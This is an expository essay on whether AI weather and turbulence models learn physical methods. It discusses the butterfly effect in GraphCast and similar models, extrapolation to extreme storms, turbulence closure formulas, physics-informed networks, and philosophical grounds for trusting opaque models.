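In physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grow fastest. They start in storm clouds, spread to larger scales and make even the largest weather patterns unpredictable after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig tested six AI models for it, including GraphCast, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They ran each model five times from 26 June 2021, varying the starting state by only 0.1 per cent of its usual uncertainty. For reference, they used the physics-based model ICON with a grid fine enough to simulate storm clouds.

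In ICON, the variance of the wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, doubling roughly every 43 minutes. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. GraphCast's growth was closest to ICON's, but its differences appeared as noise spread evenly over the map, whereas ICON's appeared where it was raining. GraphCast's differences were about five times smaller on an ordinary processor than on a graphics processor, so rounding in the computer caused much of the growth. After two days, differences grew at a similar rate in all the models, including ICON. The networks therefore reproduce the slower growth of differences in large weather patterns, which matters most for today's forecasts.

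Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this with an extended version of the Lorenz-96 equations, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. In networks trained on all the variables, at the shortest time step, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the equations themselves, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

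Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, behaved similarly. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small differences grew slowly. With one-hour steps, the differences grew much faster and the forecasts were useful for 2.0 days. Some of that growth may be an artefact, since the one-hour version produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the one-hour version shows the true butterfly effect.

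Researchers also trained networks to predict the past. A solver can't do this, because running friction or the spreading of heat backwards amplifies errors. If a process halves a quantity at every step, undoing ten steps multiplies any error by 1,024. A network trained on ERA5 gave useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days back, while the same design trained to forecast gave useful estimates up to 9.1 days ahead. A regression can estimate the past because it only needs typical relations between earlier and later weather, and training penalizes large errors.

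This is probably the best evidence that such networks don't solve the atmosphere's equations in the usual way. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones, without the errors that come from simulating each small motion. The evidence is only indirect for GraphCast, because the networks that predict the past are separate from those that forecast, and GraphCast has a different design.

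### Storms stronger than any in training

The balance between wind and pressure around a hurricane's eye holds at any wind speed, so a model that used it as a general rule would have some basis for forecasting storms stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, another AI weather model, could forecast such storms in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one copy on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data with Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed. Both forecast global weather about equally well, but the second couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms from later years.

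Other copies of FourCastNet were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, and these had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there. FourCastNet can apparently transfer what it learns about strong storms from one ocean to another, but can't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. This fits a method that relies on relations seen in training better than one that calculates forces. Sun and colleagues expect the same of other models trained in similar ways, though they tested only FourCastNet.

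Ordinary hurricane forecasts have a related weakness. According to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, leading AI models predict storm tracks well but can struggle with wind patterns, which cause much of the damage.

Newer models may do better on some extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in 2025 that physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models that give a range of possible outcomes, instead of a single forecast, did better than physics-based models on record-breaking heat. But a heat record may exceed the training data by only a degree or so, which is a smaller gap than Sun and colleagues created by removing three categories of storm.

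## Whether an understandable method is a more reliable one

GraphCast forecasts the weather well, although nobody can describe its method. A method that people understand can also be unreliable. In simulations of turbulence, a short formula that physicists have known since the 1970s fits the data almost perfectly but makes the simulation break down, while a network with about a million parameters does the same job successfully.

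Understanding a method can help people predict where it will fail and sometimes repair it, but it doesn't make the method reliable. If a neural network learned the method, people also need to know whether the network keeps using it on untested inputs.

### A formula that fits and fails

A simulation of the ocean or the atmosphere divides the flow into cells and can't represent eddies smaller than a cell. These eddies still affect the larger flow, so the simulation needs a closure, a rule that estimates their effect from the flow it can resolve.

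The missing effect comes from averaging. Suppose the wind rises steadily from 4 to 6 metres per second across one cell. The simulation stores only the average, 5, whose square is 25. But momentum transport depends on the average of the square, which is 25.33. The closure has to supply the missing 0.33, which is the square of the change across the cell (2² = 4) divided by 12.

Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, searched for closures automatically. They ran detailed simulations of two-dimensional turbulence and of a fluid heated from below, averaged the results onto coarser grids and calculated the true missing effect, called the subgrid stress. A regression then fitted this stress with a library of 546 candidate terms and repeatedly dropped the terms with the most uncertain weights. For turbulence it kept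 returning the same formula. The part for motion in the x direction is

τ = (Δ²/12)[(∂u/∂x)² + (∂u/∂y)²]

where τ is the stress, u is the velocity in that direction and Δ is the width of the averaging. This is the wind example extended to two directions. In one flow the fitted constant was 11.7 instead of 12. Physicists call the formula the nonlinear gradient model and derive it from a Taylor expansion. The derivation uses no property of the fluid, which explains why the regression found nearly the same constant in every flow.

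In two-dimensional turbulence, the formula's correlation with the true stress was about 0.99, but every simulation that used it became unstable, developing fine ripples and eventually blowing up.

Jakhar and colleagues think the likely reason is that the formula misses the energy transfer between large and small eddies. Turbulence passes energy both ways between them, but in two dimensions the formula gives exactly zero transfer at every point. For example, when a flow stretches the fluid in one direction and squeezes it equally in the other, the formula gives the same stress in both directions, so the large-scale flow regains through the squeezing whatever energy it loses through the stretching.

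A correlation can miss this because energy transfer depends on direction as well as size. Two equal forces that point 5 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but if an object moves at right angles to one of them, only the other does work. Similarly, the formula can reproduce the stress closely but misalign it with the stretching.

The explanation doesn't cover the heated fluid, where the researchers averaged only horizontally. The formula transferred kinetic energy fairly well there, but the simulations still became unstable. The researchers suspect that the formula misrepresents how potential energy returns from small scales to large ones.

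The older Smagorinsky model, from 1963, has the opposite strengths. It treats small eddies as extra viscosity. Its correlation with the true stress is below 0.5, but its simulations are stable because it keeps removing energy, often too much. In the ocean it can even remove energy where the net effect should be to add it, since *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026) finds that the net transfer in a high-resolution climate model runs from the unresolved eddies to the larger ones. Both closures are short and easy to understand, so those qualities can't explain why only one of them is stable.

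### Filters inside a network that works

Jakhar and colleagues point to a convolutional network that Guan and others had earlier trained to minimize nearly the same squared error as the regression. The network's correlation with the true effect of the small eddies was also above 0.95, but simulations that used it were stable and accurate. Minimizing squared error therefore does not by itself explain the formula's failure.

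Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, examined networks of this kind. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across a map. Each hidden layer had 4,096 kernels of 5 by 5 weights. The researchers could learn nothing from the raw weights, but when they calculated how each kernel affects patterns of different wavelengths, they recognised low-pass filters, which keep broad patterns; high-pass filters, which keep fine detail; and band-pass filters, which keep what lies between.

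This explains less than it seems to, because every kernel strengthens some wavelengths relative to others and so is a filter of some kind. What the network computes depends on how thousands of kernels combine with the non-linear steps in between. Subel and colleagues say that the physics learned by the entire network is still hard to understand. *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025) found the same types of filter in networks for ocean turbulence, and also says that more is needed to explain how the kernels process information.

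Familiar filters also did not make the networks reliable on other flows. Subel and colleagues tested three changes: from decaying turbulence to turbulence driven by a steady force, from one Reynolds number to another 100 times higher, and from a force acting at small scales to one acting at large scales. Each time, the simulation got the energy of the smaller eddies wrong. Retraining one or two early layers with a tenth as much data as before fixed the problem.

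The filters did help explain why this worked. The new flows differed from the old ones at several scales, including large ones, and retraining the second layer turned a few nearly inactive kernels into low-pass filters. Retraining the tenth layer produced no clear low-pass filters, and in one case the simulation stayed as poor as before.

### Repairing the formula

People can calculate from the nonlinear gradient model's formula, without running a simulation, that its energy transfer is zero. That result suggested a repair, which Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) made in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*. They changed the criterion for choosing how many terms to keep, so that a closure had to reproduce the energy transfer as well as the stress. The search then selected, from a library of 930 terms, the nonlinear gradient formula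 plus a term made of second derivatives and multiplied by Δ⁴/288.

This is the next term of the same Taylor expansion. The three researchers acknowledge that someone could have derived it decades ago, but nobody had been sure what was wrong with the old formula, and most people preferred Smagorinsky-type closures. The extended formula transfers about 62 per cent of the true energy, up from none with the old one. Simulations with it stayed stable as long as the grid was fine enough to capture more than 80 per cent of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid rotates.

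The extended formula has further limits. *Data-driven modeling of multiscale phenomena with applications to fluid turbulence* (2025) reached it by a different search and reported that it still doesn't describe the energy transfer accurately. Ugliotti, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model*, found that it becomes unstable at higher Reynolds numbers, as does a convolutional closure that had looked stable in its original tests. In the earlier tests, ordinary viscosity removed much more energy than the closures did, which could have hidden their faults.

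Ugliotti and colleagues instead gave the stress from the unresolved eddies its own equation of motion. In one set of decaying flows, the simulated swirls stayed almost perfectly correlated with the true ones for about 180 turnover times (one turnover time is roughly how long an eddy takes to turn). With the other closures, the correlation began to fall at once. But the new closure is no longer a single short formula. They had to add terms that damp the finest scales, and the best value for one constant ranged from 0.1 to 0.25 across their data. They chose 0.25 because the simulations ran best with it.

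Others have made simulations stable without first explaining the instability. *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023) adds filters to an earlier formula for ocean eddies, which a machine-learning search had also discovered. *Gradient-Aware AI Agents for Autonomous Turbulence Model Discovery via Differentiable CFD* (2026) describes AI agents that search for closures. The best closure they found was the Smagorinsky model when they could use only formulas, and a convolutional network when they could use only networks. The network was trained on the results of the running simulation instead of the stress alone, and it reduced the simulation's error score from 9.5 without a closure to 1.96. This kind of training directly tests whether a closure works in a simulation, which a good fit to the stress did not guarantee.

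### Small violations of an equation

A physics-informed network takes a place and a time as inputs and outputs the solution to an equation at that point, such as the speed of a fluid. Its training penalizes any difference between the two sides of the equation.

Whether a small violation of the equation guarantees a small error depends on the equation. For a quantity that decays according to dx/dt = −x, if the network starts from the right value and never violates the equation by more than 0.001, its error can't exceed 0.001 either. For dx/dt = x with a starting value of zero, the true solution stays at zero. The curve 0.001(eᵗ − 1) also starts at zero and violates this equation by only 0.001 at every moment, but it reaches about 22 after 10 units of time.

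An accurate solution doesn't show that the network's internal computation follows the equation. To investigate whether it does, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues built a tool (*A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, 2026) and tested it on a network trained to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen into shocks.

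The tool multiplies all the weights in one layer by a factor slightly above 1 and measures how much this changes each of seven quantities, including the velocity, its rates of change and the viscosity's effects. It matches each quantity to the layer that changes it most, and repeats this 100 times. The researchers then checked whether the most frequent match stayed the same when they tested the network over different periods.

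| Times tested | Prediction error | Average squared violation | Matches unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, the whole training range | 3.9% | 0.00019 | baseline |
| 0.5 to 0.8, inside the training range | 5.4% | 0.00010 | 2 of 7 |
| 0.5 to 1.5, partly outside it | 5.9% | 0.028 | 2 of 7 |
| 1 to 2, outside it | 31.8% | 0.33 | 1 of 7 |

Most of the matches changed even inside the training range, where the violation was smallest. When the tool changed the layer it had matched to viscosity, the network also usually responded in the wrong direction.

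These results are weaker evidence of a disorderly network than they first appear. Many of the original matches were close. The layer matched to the velocity's slope came first in only 23 of the 100 repeats, and chance alone would put each of the seven layers first in about 14. The network was also trained with a single value for viscosity, so it didn't need a component that represents viscosity, and there may be no right direction for it to respond in. Scaling an entire layer is also a crude intervention, because it changes everything the layer computes. Patkhedkar and colleagues tested only one trained network for this equation.

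Their results do show that a small violation of the equation at the times checked doesn't mean a network is accurate at other times. They trained another network on a damped spring, checking it against the equation only up to time 1, although the equation applies at all times. Its error over that period was 1.1 per cent. After that, the true motion died away around zero, but in the network's solution the mass came to rest at −1.19, where a real spring would have pulled it back.

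### Does a familiar method bring known limits?

People who want to understand a network before trusting it could argue as follows:

1. Physicists know the limits of familiar methods.
2. This network follows a familiar method.
3. Physicists therefore know this network's limits.

According to this conclusion, the method's limits would be known, but they may still be narrow. If a network turned out to use the nonlinear gradient model, people would know from the argument not to run a simulation with it. That is useful because the network's correlation of 0.99 would otherwise give them reason to think they could.

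But physicists don't always know the limits of familiar methods. Researchers had seen the nonlinear gradient model fail in three-dimensional simulations since the 1990s, yet in 2023 Jakhar and colleagues wrote that the exact reasons were still unclear. One set of tests suggested that the extended formula would stay stable on a fine enough grid, but a later set found instability at higher Reynolds numbers. A method's limits can also depend on the rest of the program. Leapfrog, for example, conserves energy well with equal time steps but not when the program varies them in the usual way.

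The second premise is harder to establish. Researchers can show that a network matches a method only on the inputs they test, and the match may fail elsewhere. Suppose a network calculates air resistance, which grows with the square of speed, and closely matches v² in tests at speeds between 0 and 1. If it is an ordinary network that replaces negative values with zero, its output continues in a straight line beyond the last bend it has learned. At a speed of 3 it would give about 5 instead of 9. Someone who concluded from the tests that the network squares the speed would therefore predict its output wrongly at higher speeds.

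Real networks can also depart from a simple rule on some inputs. Liu's single attention head followed the rule for uniform motion on small inputs but departed from it on large ones. The dark matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted from a network stayed accurate on unusually dense halos, while the network itself lost accuracy.

Interventions improve the evidence, and in Liao and Cao's shortcut task, a measure of what the networks used distinguished those that generalized from those that didn't. But interventions also test a network only on particular inputs. Strengthening an ordinary hurricane inside GraphCast provides little evidence about how it would handle a record one, and FourCastNet couldn't forecast the strongest storms when its training data contained only weak ones.

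People can be much surer of the match when they can read the whole method from the weights. This is possible for the neural ODE with one adjustable number, whose predictions anyone can calculate at any step size, but not yet for networks the size of GraphCast.

If a network follows a familiar method exactly, people can usually discard the network and run the method directly, much as Lemos and colleagues replaced part of theirs with Newton's law. People keep a network because it works better, runs faster or handles messier data. If it predicts better, the improvement comes from something the familiar method leaves out, and the method's known limits don't apply to that part.

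### Trust that rests on testing

Scientists already trust many calculations that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. They take this to mean that the person can't access and check every step. By that standard, most computer simulations are opaque to everyone, even those that solve well-known equations, because they have too many steps to check.

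Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in believing the results. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Someone with a reliable espresso machine has good reason to expect a good cup tomorrow, whether or not they know how the machine works. The evidence that a simulation is reliable can come from four sources:

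- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match the world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether different models give the same result. In one of their examples, two very different models simulate the spread of influenza in Italy.
- A record of past successes and failures shows how well the method has worked.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though they consider it a weak source on its own.

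They add that researchers must also be able to defend these sources. An unreliable check does little to support the results. They admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

They write about simulation, but they expect much of the argument to extend to other uses of computers if suitable checks exist. Some do exist for networks that model physical systems. The convergence test of Krishnapriyan and colleagues is a form of verification for neural ODEs. The error bound for the decaying quantity is another, since it holds for any network that keeps the violation below 0.001, however the network works internally. But applying the bound requires showing that the violation is that small at every moment, not just at the moments sampled.

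Robustness is harder to judge, because two weather networks trained on the same reconstruction of past weather may share its gaps. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independently built models. For instance, Pangu-Weather and Aurora both fail to show the rapid growth of tiny disturbances seen in physics-based models.

A more basic problem is that a record of success supports trust in similar situations but doesn't show which situations are similar. The extended turbulence formula had a good record at moderate Reynolds numbers, and nothing in that record showed that higher ones were different in kind. Ugliotti and colleagues explained the difference by comparing the energy removed by viscosity with the energy removed by the closure, and they recommend that future tests cover flows in which the closure removes more. Understanding a method thus helps people choose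 what to test. But for conditions close to past ones, such as tomorrow's weather in an ordinary week, a long record is probably a better reason for trust than a partial account of the network's hidden states.

Some scientists want to learn about the world from a network, as well as get forecasts from it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks whether they give up understanding when they choose an opaque model, and argues that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) summarises the remedy as looking outside the model for that evidence. According to Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Sullivan thinks that a network can show only how a phenomenon might come about until scientists have such evidence.

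The turbulence closures fit this view quite well. People could read the nonlinear gradient model, but they lacked evidence that matching the stress was enough to make a simulated flow behave like a real one. The view seems too favorable to opaque models, though, when the goal is an explanation. To learn from GraphCast why a storm strengthened, someone has to know which properties of the storm the forecast depended on, and evidence from outside the model isn't enough to show that on its own.

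Opacity matters least when a network only suggests an idea. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but people can't know which algorithm it carries out, because the algorithm developed during training. They may not need to know if they can check the network's suggestion independently. The extra term in the turbulence formula came from an automated search, but anyone can now derive it by hand, and the derivation would be just as good if the search had been opaque. Nobody can confirm a ten-day weather forecast until the ten days are over, so until then people have to rely on the accuracy of the network's past forecasts.
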